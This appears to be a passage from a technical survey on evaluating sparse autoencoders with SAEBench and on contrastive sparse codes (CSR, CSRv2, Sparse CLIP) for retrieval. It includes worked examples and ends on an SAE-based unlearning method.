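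The ranking of methods also changed from test to test. On Gemma-2-2B at L0s under 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, then Matryoshka, with ReLU last. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, TPP and SCR), mostly at L0s between 40 and 200. When the probe could use only one latent, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest, despite having the worst reconstructions.

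Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every method. But they also made absorption worse for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR scores for most. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore favour larger dictionaries, even where they divide general concepts among many latents.

The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared at L0s above 200, and it did not appear in SCR on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly for the tests to work.

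### Are the benchmarks reliable?

Two of the five tests that favoured Matryoshka SAEs have since turned out to be poor measures of quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the SAEBench tests by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking the scores as SAEs trained, and comparing some scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

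TPP and SCR did badly on all three. When a test deleted the 50 most relevant latents, a difference in TPP between two SAEs had to exceed 0.083 to be reliable, but the average score was 0.094. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, so less-trained SAEs scored higher. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, which contained 16,384 known features, and built a perfect SAE from those features. With ten latents deleted, the perfect SAE had a lower SCR score than 11 of the trained ones, and TPP scores did not correlate with how well the latents matched the true features.

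Sparse probing was more reliable, especially in a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five. With one latent per probe, the smallest reliable difference in accuracy was 0.004 for the new version and 0.035 for the original. A threshold of 0.035 is large because Karvonen and colleagues found that most SAEs scored close together on this test. RAVEL's combined score was also stable, though Chanin could not check it against known features because it requires a real language model. He did not audit the absorption test, which checks for one specific failure. The case for Matryoshka SAEs therefore rests mainly on absorption and RAVEL, with some support from probing.

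Small design changes are harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were distinguishable from random variation between runs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and squared error was the most stable measure. This gives researchers a practical reason to compare variants by reconstruction, although reconstruction can favour the wrong dictionary when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0.

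On the artificial data, sparse probing scores tracked how well the latents' directions matched the true features more closely than they tracked whether the latents were active at the right times. A probe sets its own threshold, so it can ignore weak activity in a latent that is active too often. In most of the SAE types Chanin tested, the directions stayed accurate at high L0, but the timing got worse once L0 passed an optimum. The L0 of about 200 where probing peaked may therefore be good for finding directions but too high for someone who treats every active latent as a sign that its feature is present. The first-letter latents, which Chanin and colleagues judged by the timing of their activity, did best at an L0 of 25 to 100.

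## How contrastive sparse codes are trained and how much accuracy they lose

An ordinary SAE learns only to reconstruct its input. A search system that uses sparse codes finds results by comparing them, so inputs with similar meanings should have similar codes. Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR) adds a contrastive loss to a TopK SAE for this purpose. Wen and colleagues designed CSR to reduce the computation and storage that search requires, not to interpret models. A text embedding may have 4,096 numbers, and a search engine may have to compare it with millions of others. A code with 32 active latents can be stored as only 32 positions and 32 values.

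### How CSR works

CSR trains only the SAE and leaves the embedding model frozen. Each training step works as follows:

1. The embedding model turns every input in a batch into a vector x of d numbers.
2. The encoder computes M pre-activations, usually with M = 4d, and applies TopK and then ReLU.
3. The decoder reconstructs x from the k active latents, with squared error L(k), and again from the 4k largest, with squared error L(4k).
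4. Dead latents try to reconstruct the error that the active ones left, as in Gao and colleagues' SAEs. The squared error of this attempt is the auxiliary loss.
5. A contrastive loss compares the codes of the inputs in the batch with one another.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSR}} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\mathcal{L}(4k) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

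With k = 32, the second term is the error of a code with 128 active latents. It gives a gradient to latents ranked just outside the top 32 and lets one trained SAE work at several values of k. The weights β and γ scale the last two terms.

If input i has the code zᵢ and its partner in a positive pair has the code zᵢ⁺, the contrastive loss for that input is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_i^+}}{e^{z_i \cdot z_i^+} + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j}}$$

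Suppose an input's code has a dot product of 3 with its partner's code, and of 1 and 0 with the codes of two other inputs. The loss is then 0.17. If the 1 were also a 3, the loss would be 0.72. Latents are never negative, so the dot product of two codes is zero only when they share no active latent, and otherwise it is positive. The loss is therefore lower when unrelated inputs use different latents, which spreads activity over more of the dictionary. Wen and colleagues found fewer dead latents with this loss than without it at k = 8, 16 and 32.

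Papers describe CSR's positive pairs differently. Wen and colleagues' printed formula multiplies each code by itself, which leaves its partner unspecified, but for text classification and clustering they treat texts with the same label as positive pairs. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, describes CSR's pairs as self-supervised, for example two crops of one image. Pairs with the same label give CSR information about the test categories that a plain SAE does not receive.

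CSR is trained with both a reconstruction loss and a contrastive loss. Comparing it with an SAE therefore tests the effect of adding the contrastive loss, but cannot show how a purely contrastive code would perform. Later work has adopted the same combination, including *No More K-means* (2026), which applies it to search systems that store a separate vector for every token of a document.

### Image classification

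Wen and colleagues trained an SAE and CSR on embeddings from ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each embedding has 2,048 numbers, and each code has 8,192 latents. They tested both methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured nearest-neighbour accuracy on 50,000 test images, searching 1.3 million other images for neighbours, and also trained linear probes to predict the label from the code.

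| k | Nearest neighbour, SAE | Nearest neighbour, CSR | Linear probe, SAE | Linear probe, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.14% | 67.78% | 73.46% | 73.62% |
| 16 | 68.14% | 69.17% | 74.60% | 74.75% |
| 32 | 68.91% | 70.15% | 75.28% | 75.44% |
| 64 | 69.69% | 70.94% | 75.81% | 75.88% |
| 256 | 70.35% | 71.31% | 76.27% | 76.25% |
| Full embedding | 71.19% | 71.19% | 76.87% | 76.87% |

Neither the SAE nor CSR loses much accuracy. At k = 32, when one latent in 256 is active, nearest-neighbour accuracy falls by 2.3 points for the SAE and 1.0 for CSR. CSR's advantage is about 1.2 points from k = 32 to k = 128 but only 0.6 at k = 8, so the contrastive loss does not help more here when fewer latents are active.

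The probes differ little in accuracy, mostly by less than 0.2 points, which is about the standard error of a single accuracy score on 50,000 images. A probe learns its own weight for every latent, whereas a nearest-neighbour search uses the code without reweighting it. The contrastive loss also had little influence in this experiment because γ was 0.1, a tenth of its value in the text and image–text experiments.

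Sparse coding improves accuracy more than the contrastive loss does. Matryoshka Representation Learning (MRL) trains a whole embedding model so that the first few numbers of each embedding can be used as a shorter embedding. With eight numbers, MRL had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 62.19%. The SAE was five points better with eight active latents, and the contrastive loss added another 0.6 points. This comparison slightly favours the sparse codes, because they must store the positions of the active latents as well as their values.

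The loss of accuracy also depends on the embedding. On a stronger version of ResNet-50, CSR scored 73.84% at k = 8, compared with 75.19% for the full embeddings. This loss of 1.4 points is smaller than the 3.4 points lost on the original version.

### Text classification, clustering and retrieval

For text, Wen and colleagues converted 4,096-number embeddings from NV-Embed-V2 into codes with 32 of 16,384 latents active. They trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset. Retrieval scores are NDCG@10, a rating of the first ten search results from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to relevant results near the top. The other scores are accuracies.

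| Task | Dataset | Full embedding | SAE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | MTOPIntent | 93.58 | 87.43 | 89.86 |
| Classification | Banking77 | 92.20 | 88.11 | 91.02 |
| Classification | TweetSentiment | 79.73 | 75.19 | 78.55 |
| Clustering | Biorxiv, titles and abstracts | 53.61 | 51.02 | 53.49 |
| Clustering | Biorxiv, titles | 49.60 | 48.68 | 49.13 |
| Clustering | TwentyNewsgroups | 64.82 | 58.63 | 63.05 |
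| Retrieval | FiQA | 62.65 | 49.18 | 57.54 |
| Retrieval | NFCorpus | 43.97 | 35.14 | 38.06 |
| Retrieval | SciFact | 77.93 | 66.04 | 71.17 |

On average, the SAE lost 4.9 points in classification, 3.2 in clustering and 11.4 in retrieval, while CSR lost 2.0, 0.8 and 5.9. On FiQA, a set of questions about finance, the SAE lost 13.5 points and CSR lost 5.1. Retrieval probably suffers most because it requires finer distinctions. To classify a bank customer's message, a code needs only enough detail to separate 77 kinds of request, but to retrieve the answer to a finance question, it needs enough to distinguish one passage from thousands on similar subjects.

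CSR still loses accuracy when k is very low. On another embedding model, Guo and colleagues measured an average retrieval score for CSR of 45.2 at k = 64, 34.8 at k = 16 and 16.1 at k = 2, compared with 49.4 for the full embedding.

### Matching images with text

The contrastive loss makes the largest difference when the query and the results are different kinds of data. CLIP models embed images and captions in a shared space, so a photograph lies close to its description. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings on the captioned photographs of MS COCO. They then trained an SAE and CSR, each with 2,048 latents used for both images and text. The scores are Recall@5, which measures how often the first five results include a correct match.

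| k | Image to text, SAE | Image to text, CSR | Text to image, SAE | Text to image, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 71.21 | 71.41 | 82.58 | 83.49 |
| 128 | 64.67 | 69.34 | 76.70 | 81.04 |
| 64 | 56.30 | 62.75 | 69.45 | 78.10 |
| Full embedding | 74.42 | 74.42 | 86.47 | 86.47 |

In text-to-image retrieval, the gap between the SAE and CSR grows from 0.9 points at k = 256 to 8.7 at k = 64, where the SAE has lost 17.0 points and CSR 8.4. On Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, the gap grows from 1.2 points to 7.2. The text-to-image and image-to-text labels may be swapped, because CLIP models usually find a correct caption more easily than the correct image, but the gap widens in both directions.

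At k = 64, the SAE scores below a 64-number MRL embedding (72.43), while CSR stays above it. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) point to a likely reason in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*: SAEs trained only to reconstruct CLIP embeddings tend to learn latents that are active for images or for text but not for both. Wen and colleagues report that CSR also has trouble here, with its share of dead latents rising sharply as k falls. They did not see this at similar values of k on images or text alone.

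### Does the advantage carry over to new data?

A contrastive loss can improve a test score by adapting the code to the dataset, so training and testing on the same dataset may overstate the benefit. In image–text matching, CSR kept its advantage over the SAE on a different dataset. Wen and colleagues trained both on CC3M, about three million captioned images from the web, and tested them on MS COCO without further training. At k = 64, the text-to-image scores were 53.56 for the SAE and 61.90 for CSR, both far below the full embedding's 83.03.

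In medical search, contrastive training helped on new questions about the same texts, but the advantage disappeared on new data. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings from three models, with and without a contrastive loss. The positive pairs were questions and relevant passages from CURE, a collection of 244,600 medical texts. On new questions about these texts, removing the contrastive loss lowered NDCG@10 by 6.8 to 12.3 points at k = 64 to 256. With Google's Gemini embeddings at k = 64, the SAE scored 58.1 with the contrastive loss and 45.8 without it, compared with 52.8 for the full embedding.

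A sparse code contains no information about a text that the embedding lacks, so the improvement must come from adapting the comparison to CURE. Sparsity contributes little to it. Bouchacourt and Brison also trained SAEs with as many active latents as the embedding has numbers, and removing the contrastive loss still lowered the score by 7.0 to 9.5 points. On five other medical datasets, sparse codes trained with the contrastive loss scored between 1.5 points higher and 3.9 points lower than those trained without it. On NFCorpus, with Gemini embeddings and k = 64, both kinds of sparse code scored about 33, compared with 42.2 for the full embedding.

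CSR's eight-point advantage on FiQA probably comes partly from this adaptation, since the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The result for image–text matching may differ because CC3M covers far more subjects than CURE's 1,400 training questions. It may also differ because matching images with captions requires latents that respond to both, whatever the subject.

### Removing the reconstruction loss

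The SAE baseline shows what CSR loses without its contrastive term. In *PUMA*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) also ran the opposite test. Their codes have 32,768 latents and are computed from the embeddings of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a model for text, images and combinations of the two. Their training combines reconstruction and contrastive losses with several others, including one that keeps the dot product of two codes close to that of the original embeddings.

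In one test, CIRR, the system has to find an image from a reference picture and a written change to it. With k = 160, the full method had an NDCG@10 of 43.6, compared with 42.4 for the original embeddings. Without the decoder and the reconstruction loss, the score fell to 36.3. Some of this drop may come from dead latents, because the auxiliary loss that revives them also needs the decoder. In a separate test at k = 128, removing only the auxiliary loss lowered the score from 43.3 to 39.8. Removing the contrastive term from the first of two training stages lowered it to 40.6, even though the second stage was still contrastive.

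On MS COCO, Attimonelli and colleagues' sparse codes matched the original embeddings at k = 144, with an NDCG@10 of 71.9 compared with 71.8. Sparsity therefore doesn't make CSR's accuracy losses in image–text retrieval unavoidable, though this embedding model is larger and its training used additional loss terms.

### Sparse CLIP

Researchers can get a purely contrastive code by training the embedding model itself to be sparse. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with two changes to ordinary CLIP training. They applied a ReLU to the output, which makes every entry nonnegative, and widened the output 72-fold, from 768 entries to 55,296. Each output entry serves as a latent. The model has no decoder or reconstruction loss and is trained only with CLIP's usual contrastive loss on image-caption pairs.

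This loss has no sparsity penalty, yet the outputs become sparse. Two non-negative vectors have a cosine similarity of zero only if no entry is active in both, so the simplest way to separate unrelated inputs is to leave most entries at zero. In small trials with 15 million image–caption pairs, the ReLU and the wider output were both necessary. Without the ReLU, every entry stayed active and widening the output did not improve accuracy. Adding the ReLU without widening the output reduced accuracy. TopK and an L1 penalty both gave worse accuracy than the ReLU alone, perhaps because they cut the number of active latents sharply at the start of training, while the ReLU reduced it gradually.

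Qin and colleagues control sparsity indirectly, by capping the factor that scales cosine similarities in the loss. A lower cap gives sparser codes, for reasons they do not fully understand, but too low a cap reduces accuracy. They trained two full-size models on 2.2 billion pairs, with caps of 50 and 40, and a dense model for comparison.

| | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
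| Classification, average of six datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six datasets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Classifying marked objects | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption, first result | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding a caption for an image, first result | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Classification accuracy hardly changes, but retrieval gets worse as the code gets sparser. Average classification accuracy rose by half a point only because of ImageNet-A, where it rose from 67.8 to 71.9. On the other five datasets, the average fell by 0.2 points, and on ImageNet itself accuracy fell from 78.0 to 77.1. The wider output also gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from the extra parameters or from sparsity.

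A share of 0.47% still means several hundred active latents. The average L0 was between 281 and 469, depending on the model and the images, which is more than a third of the 768 numbers in the dense embedding. These results therefore don't show how contrastive codes perform at limits such as k = 32 or k = 64, where reconstruction-only codes lose the most in retrieval.

At a similar number of active latents, Sparse CLIP lost less retrieval accuracy than CSR on MS COCO. Recall@5, averaged over both retrieval directions, fell from 76.1 to 66.0 with CSR trained on CC3M at k = 256, and from 76.7 to 73.5 with Sparse+. Sparse CLIP may have lost less because it trains the whole model, but it also had hundreds of times more training data and a much wider code.

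The comparison with an SAE in *Sparse CLIP* is weaker evidence. It uses a public SAE from the Prisma project, trained on layer 11 of a smaller CLIP model, and tests the reconstructed activations instead of the code. Replacing that model's activations with the reconstructions lowered its average classification score from 57.5 to 56.6. A fair test of the training method would need an SAE trained on the output of Sparse CLIP's dense baseline.

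### Measuring interpretability without a decoder

Sparse CLIP has no reconstruction error, because it has no decoder. To compare its latents with those of SAEs, Qin and colleagues used Clarity, a measure of how similar the images that activate each latent are:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} \frac{1}{|I_i|(|I_i|-1)} \sum_{\substack{a,b \in I_i \\ a \neq b}} \cos\big(e(a), e(b)\big)$$

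Here Iᵢ is the set of images that activate latent i, F is the set of latents active on at least two images, and e(a) is the embedding of image a from OpenAI's original CLIP model. A latent active on three images with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 contributes 0.7 to the average.

On ImageNet, Sparse+ had a Clarity of 0.559 and the Prisma SAE 0.519, against a baseline of 0.485 for the dataset. Sparse+ also used more of its dictionary: 86% of its latents were active on at least some images, compared with 45% for the SAE. Most Sparse+ latents responded to both images and text. One, for example, was most active on the word "dog" and on photographs, logos and printed words that depict or name dogs.

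Part of the difference in Clarity may come from L0, which was 344 for Sparse+ and 916 for the SAE. A latent that is active on fewer images can more easily be active only on similar ones, and Sparse+ did have a higher Clarity than the less sparse version of Sparse CLIP. Clarity also gives equal weight to every image on which a latent's activation exceeds a tiny threshold. A latent that responds strongly to dogs and faintly to many other things therefore scores poorly, and a latent that is active on just two nearly identical photographs scores very well.

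## Why the two objectives lose accuracy differently

When k is small, a model trained with a reconstruction loss drops the parts of an activation that add least to its squared length, while a model trained with a contrastive loss drops the parts that do not help match an input with its partner in a positive pair. The two losses can lead to opposite codes, and which code keeps more accuracy depends on which inputs are paired.

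### What a single latent represents

Suppose a set of photographs shows cats and dogs, by day and by night, with all four combinations equally common. Each photograph's activation has a component of +3 for day or −3 for night, and a perpendicular component of +1 for cat or −1 for dog. An SAE without biases has two latents and k = 1. Latents can't be negative, so representing a component takes one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values. The two latents can therefore represent either the lighting or the animal, but not both.

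The table compares the two codes. The contrastive losses are computed with the active latent set to 1 and with one partner and one negative for each photograph. The negative is a photograph whose code the original photograph's code should not resemble. When the partner shares the animal or the lighting, the negative differs in that property. In the last row, the negative is a random photograph.

| | Day–night code | Cat–dog code |
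|---|---|---|
| Variance kept | 90% | 10% |
| Squared error | 1 | 9 |
| Accuracy at telling cats from dogs | 50% | 100% |
| Contrastive loss, partner shows the same animal | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive loss, partner has the same lighting | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Contrastive loss, partner is the photograph itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training on reconstruction produces the day–night code, because dropping the animal adds only 1² to the reconstruction error, while dropping the lighting adds 3². This code keeps 90% of the variance, but classifying cats and dogs from it is no more accurate than guessing.

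When each photograph's partner shows the same animal, the contrastive loss is lower for the cat–dog code. A cat's code has a dot product of 1 with its partner's code and 0 with the negative's, so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. With the day–night code, the partner and the negative each match the photograph's lighting half the time, and the loss averages about 0.75. If the partners shared the lighting instead, the same contrastive loss would lead to the day–night code, and accuracy would be at chance. The advantage therefore comes from the choice of pairs, which provides information about the task that the activations alone do not.

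The conflict disappears when the code can represent both components. With four latents and k = 2, it can represent the lighting and the animal together. Four latents are also enough at k = 1 if each represents one combination of lighting and animal, but this doesn't scale, because 20 independent two-way properties would require over a million latents.

This helps to explain why the contrastive loss made little difference on ImageNet but a large one in image–text retrieval. ResNet-50 was trained to classify the same 1,000 categories that the test uses, so differences between categories probably make up much of the variance in its embeddings, and both losses preserve those differences. In CLIP embeddings, the difference between images and captions may act like the lighting in the example, since it can add variance without helping to match a caption to its image.

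### When each input is its own positive

The loss that Wen and colleagues print for CSR, with each code as its own partner, corresponds to the last row of the table. For input i, it simplifies to

$$\ell_i = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_j - z_i \cdot z_i}\Big)$$

This formula does not depend on which inputs are related. The loss falls when codes share fewer active latents. In a batch of three codes with k = 2 and active values of 1, the loss is ln 3, or 1.10, if all three codes use the same two latents, 0.55 if each pair shares one latent, and 0.24 if no pair shares any. Sharing latents therefore raises the loss as much for two questions about the same bank charge as for two unrelated questions.

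The contrastive loss also falls when the codes get longer, because zᵢ · zᵢ grows. The reconstruction loss limits this growth by tying each latent's value to the size of the component it represents. In the cat and dog example, the active value would then be 3 in the day–night code and 1 in the cat–dog code. The contrastive losses would be 0.35 and 0.50 instead of equal, so the contrastive loss, like the reconstruction loss, would be lower for the day–night code.

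If the pairs are instead two crops of one image, as Guo and colleagues describe, they carry some information, because training on them teaches the encoder to ignore whatever cropping changes. But two crops of a photograph usually share both the lighting and the animal, so training on them doesn't favor keeping the animal over the lighting.

At k = 32, CSR's advantage over the plain SAE averaged 2.9 points in text classification and 2.4 in clustering. Part of this advantage may come from the class labels used to form CSR's pairs for those tasks. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of CSR that they describe as self-supervised, and its advantage at k = 32 was 0.4 points in classification, 0.5 in clustering and 1.1 in retrieval. At k = 8, it was between 0.8 and 1.4 points. These smaller advantages suggest that a contrastive loss without labels adds little to a text SAE.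 However, the two comparisons don't isolate the effect of labels, because Guo and colleagues also used another embedding model and trained on several datasets at once.

### Dead latents at small k

A small k also reduces accuracy by leaving much of the dictionary untrained, because TopK trains only the latents it selects. In the text experiments of Guo and colleagues, each batch had 128 inputs and the dictionary had 16,384 latents. At k = 64, TopK makes 8,192 selections per batch, which can include at most half the dictionary. At k = 2, it makes 256, which can include at most 1.6%. The extra reconstruction term, which uses 4k latents, raises this limit only to about 6%.

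The imbalance then reinforces itself. A selected latent moves towards the inputs that activated it, which makes TopK more likely to select it again, while unselected latents stay where they are. On ImageNet embeddings, about 70% of CSR's latents were dead at k = 4. For k = 2, Guo and colleagues report between 80% and 90%.

Dead latents reduce the number of possible codes faster than they reduce the dictionary. With k = 2, a dictionary of 8,192 latents has about 33.5 million possible pairs of active latents. If 90% of the latents are dead, about 335,000 pairs remain, or 1% of the original number. Inputs that would have activated different pairs must then share a pair, so their codes differ only in the latents' values.

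Wen and colleagues tested the parts of CSR's loss separately. The auxiliary loss and the 4k term prevented some dead latents, and the contrastive loss prevented more, as one would expect from a loss that penalises shared latents. The test measured only the number of dead latents, so it does not show how much accuracy each part adds.

Wen and colleagues also varied the dictionary size. Accuracy rose until the code had four times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions, then declined, especially at small k. They suggest that very large dictionaries go partly unused. That would explain why accuracy stops rising, but unused latents should not make a code worse, so the decline probably has some other cause in training.

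### Raising accuracy at k = 2

CSRv2 (Guo et al., February 2026) is the best available test of how much dead latents matter because it addresses them separately from the choice of pairs. It makes three changes to CSR.

Annealing lowers k gradually during training. With a starting value of 64 and a target of 2, the number of active latents after t of T annealing steps is

$$k_t = \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big) \cdot 64 + \frac{t}{T} \cdot 2$$

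so it is 33 halfway through. Annealing takes up the first 70% of training, and k then stays at 2. Early on, many latents receive gradients and learn to represent something before the competition for places becomes severe.

Supervised training replaces CSR's positive pairs with labelled ones. For classification and clustering, texts with the same label form positive pairs. For retrieval, each question is paired with the documents that answer it. For judging similarity, the pairs are sentences that people rated above 3 for closeness in meaning.

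Fine-tuning trains the embedding model as well, using low-rank updates to its weights, whereas CSR trains only the sparse layer on top.

The table gives average scores on 41 text datasets for codes computed from e5-Mistral-7B embeddings. The full 4,096-dimensional embeddings score 69.99.

| Training | k = 64 | k = 16 | k = 4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 66.68 | 61.38 | 52.94 | 44.17 |
| CSR with annealing | 67.35 | 61.91 | 54.55 | 45.33 |
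| CSR with supervision | 67.32 | 62.95 | 56.36 | 49.05 |
| CSR with both | 67.58 | 63.73 | 58.62 | 53.25 |
| CSRv2 (both, plus fine-tuning) | 68.08 | 65.22 | 61.01 | 58.34 |

At k = 2, annealing cut the number of dead latents by about 70%, but on its own it recovered only 1.2 of the 25.8 points that CSR had lost. Dead latents therefore can't be the whole cause of the loss. Many of the revived latents probably described parts of the embedding that didn't matter for the tasks, like the lighting in the example.

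Supervision alone added 4.9 points. Annealing and supervision together added 9.1, 3 more than the sum of their separate gains, probably because each removes a different obstacle. Labelled pairs determine which distinctions the code should keep, but a code with few working latents cannot express many of them. With both changes, the share of dead latents fell to about 20%. Fine-tuning added another 5.1 points but hardly changed that share, which is further evidence that reviving latents is only part of the solution.

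The gain from annealing and supervision together grew from 0.9 points at k = 64 to 9.1 at k = 2. This fits the cat and dog example, in which the choice of loss matters only when the code cannot represent everything. The pattern also held for a second embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. At k = 2, CSR scored 36.29, the version with annealing and supervision scored 53.41, and full CSRv2 scored 58.53, compared with 74.92 for the full embeddings.

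Retrieval improved most. With e5-Mistral-7B at k = 2, annealing and supervision nearly doubled the retrieval score, from 16.1 to 31.6, and fine-tuning raised it to 37.5. The same steps raised the classification score from 52.5 to 66.4 and then to 71.6. The full embeddings still score well above this, at 49.4 for retrieval and 80.7 for classification.

Guo and colleagues also tried to reach more latents without annealing, by adding reconstruction terms for k = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 together. At k = 2, this scored 61.8 on classification and 24.2 on retrieval, below the 66.4 and 31.6 with annealing, and training took almost twice as long. The annealing scores come from the version that also uses labelled pairs. If the alternative did not use them, the comparison overstates the benefit of annealing.

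Two smaller experiments illustrate what a CSRv2 code keeps. Guo and colleagues had a language model describe the film reviews that most activated each latent. At k = 64, some latents responded to neutral words such as "I" and "today". At k = 2, each active latent matched either positive or negative sentiment. They also grouped the 77 kinds of request in Banking77, a set of messages to a bank, into 8 broader ones. At k = 2, a classifier using CSRv2 codes identified the broad group 88% of the time and the exact kind 17%, compared with 77% and 12% for CSR. Eight groups are easier to guess than 77 kinds, but the size of the gap suggests that two latents mostly convey the general subject.

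At k = 1, even CSRv2 scored only 42.4, and CSR scored 28.8. A single active latent assigns each text to a cluster, with one number to separate the texts inside it. The code can't combine latents, such as one for "card" and one for "lost". Guo and colleagues think this explains part of the drop, along with dead latents, which remain common at k = 1.

These results may overstate what labelled pairs would achieve elsewhere, because the pairs came from the training portions of the datasets used for testing. In medical search, the benefit of a contrastive loss disappeared on new datasets. Guo and colleagues tested CSRv2 on medical texts and novels it had not trained on, using a system that retrieves passages to answer questions. On the medical texts at k = 32, the version without fine-tuning averaged a retrieval score of 55.4, compared with 61.3 for the full embeddings and 39.0 for MRL embeddings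 shortened to 32 numbers. The test did not include CSR or a plain SAE, so it does not show whether the advantage from labels carries over to new datasets.

### A contrastive loss as matrix factorisation

The cat and dog example suggests that the two losses describe different data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, make this exact for one kind of contrastive loss. Their starting point is a table with one row and one column for each input. The entry for inputs x and x′ measures how often the two form a positive pair, relative to how common each is:

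$$\bar{A}_{xx'} = \frac{P(x, x')}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(x')}}$$

A matrix factorisation approximates such a table by a product FFᵀ, where each row of F describes one input. Let the row for x be its code z(x) multiplied by √P(x). Expanding the squared error gives

$$\lVert \bar{A} - FF^\top \rVert^2 = \text{constant} - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[z(x) \cdot z(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[(z(x) \cdot z(x'))^2\big]$$

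The middle term rewards similar codes for positive pairs, and the last term penalises similar codes for inputs drawn at random. Together they form the spectral contrastive loss. CSR's loss uses exponentials instead of squares but rewards and penalises the same similarities.

A contrastive loss is thus also a reconstruction loss, but it reconstructs the table of pairs, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations. In the cat and dog example, the table has a row and a column for each of the four kinds of photograph. If partners share the animal, the table has ½ wherever the row and column show the same animal and 0 elsewhere. The component sizes, 3 and 1, do not appear in it. A cat–dog code with an active value of √2 reproduces this table exactly, while the best day–night code leaves an error of 1.5 out of a possible 2. If each photograph is its own partner, the table has 1 along the diagonal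 and 0 elsewhere. The best cat–dog and day–night codes then have the same error, 2 out of 4, so the contrastive loss does not favor either.

Wang and colleagues restrict the codes to non-negative numbers, which helps with interpretation. An ordinary contrastive loss depends only on dot products between codes, and these don't change when every code is rotated in the same way, so individual entries have no fixed meaning. Requiring non-negative codes rules out most rotations. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees makes one entry negative.

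They prove that, under certain conditions, the best non-negative code is unique apart from the order of its entries. The theorem supposes that inputs belong to hidden classes, which may be much narrower than any labels, such as one model of car. The entry for class c is then

$$z_c(x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

so it is active only if the input may belong to that class. The theorem makes three assumptions:

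- The two members of a positive pair are independent draws from the same hidden class.
- Every class has at least one input that belongs to it alone.
- The code has as many entries as there are classes.

Wen and colleagues cite this theorem to explain why CSR uses more of its latents, but it supports that explanation only weakly. If each input is its own positive, it is also its own class. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and CSR had only 8,192 latents, so its code is too small to satisfy the third assumption. A code large enough to satisfy it would have a separate latent for every image, which would make it useless for finding similar images. The theorem also describes the minimum of the contrastive loss alone, without TopK or a reconstruction loss.

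The theorem also doesn't imply that a code will use all its entries. Wang and colleagues note that entries beyond the number of classes can stay at zero, and in one of their models, 86 of 512 entries were never active. Wen and colleagues did measure a drop in dead latents, but the penalty on shared latents explains it more simply than the theorem does.

Wang and colleagues showed that sparse codes need not lose accuracy when the whole model is trained with the non-negativity restriction. They trained image models on 100 ImageNet categories with and without it. In the non-negative version, about 90% of the entries were zero for each image, yet it did slightly better at linear classification (68.9% against 66.8%) and image retrieval (14.2 against 10.9 on a 100-point scale). Keeping only the 512 most active of its 2,048 entries did not lower its score on either test. Sparse CLIP, which uses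 the same restriction, also kept its classification accuracy but lost some retrieval accuracy.

### Contrastive training on language-model activations

CSR works on finished embeddings, while *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) applies a contrastive loss to an SAE inside a language model. Its method, SCALPEL, is for unlearning, a task in which the relevant component is small. Unlearning means making a model stop using particular information, such as facts about one person, without harming the rest of its knowledge.

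They express the problem with reconstruction as a formula. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, and an SAE's errors on them are uncorrelated too, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

Here Eⱼ is the average squared length of component j, which they call its energy, and Cⱼ is the share of that energy the SAE captures. In the cat and dog example, the lighting has an energy of 9 and the animal has an energy of 1. Capturing another fifth of the lighting's energy therefore lowers the loss by 1.8, while capturing all of the animal's energy lowers it by 1.

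In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Zehavi and colleagues compared the energy of general text with that of text about the people the model was meant to forget. The three strongest directions in the general text had about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest left in the other text after they removed those general directions. This ratio may exaggerate the difficulty, because massive activations can concentrate nearly all of a Qwen model's variance in one direction, which would inflate the figure for general text. The SAEs also trained on activations rescaled to give every entry the same variance, which probably narrows the gap.

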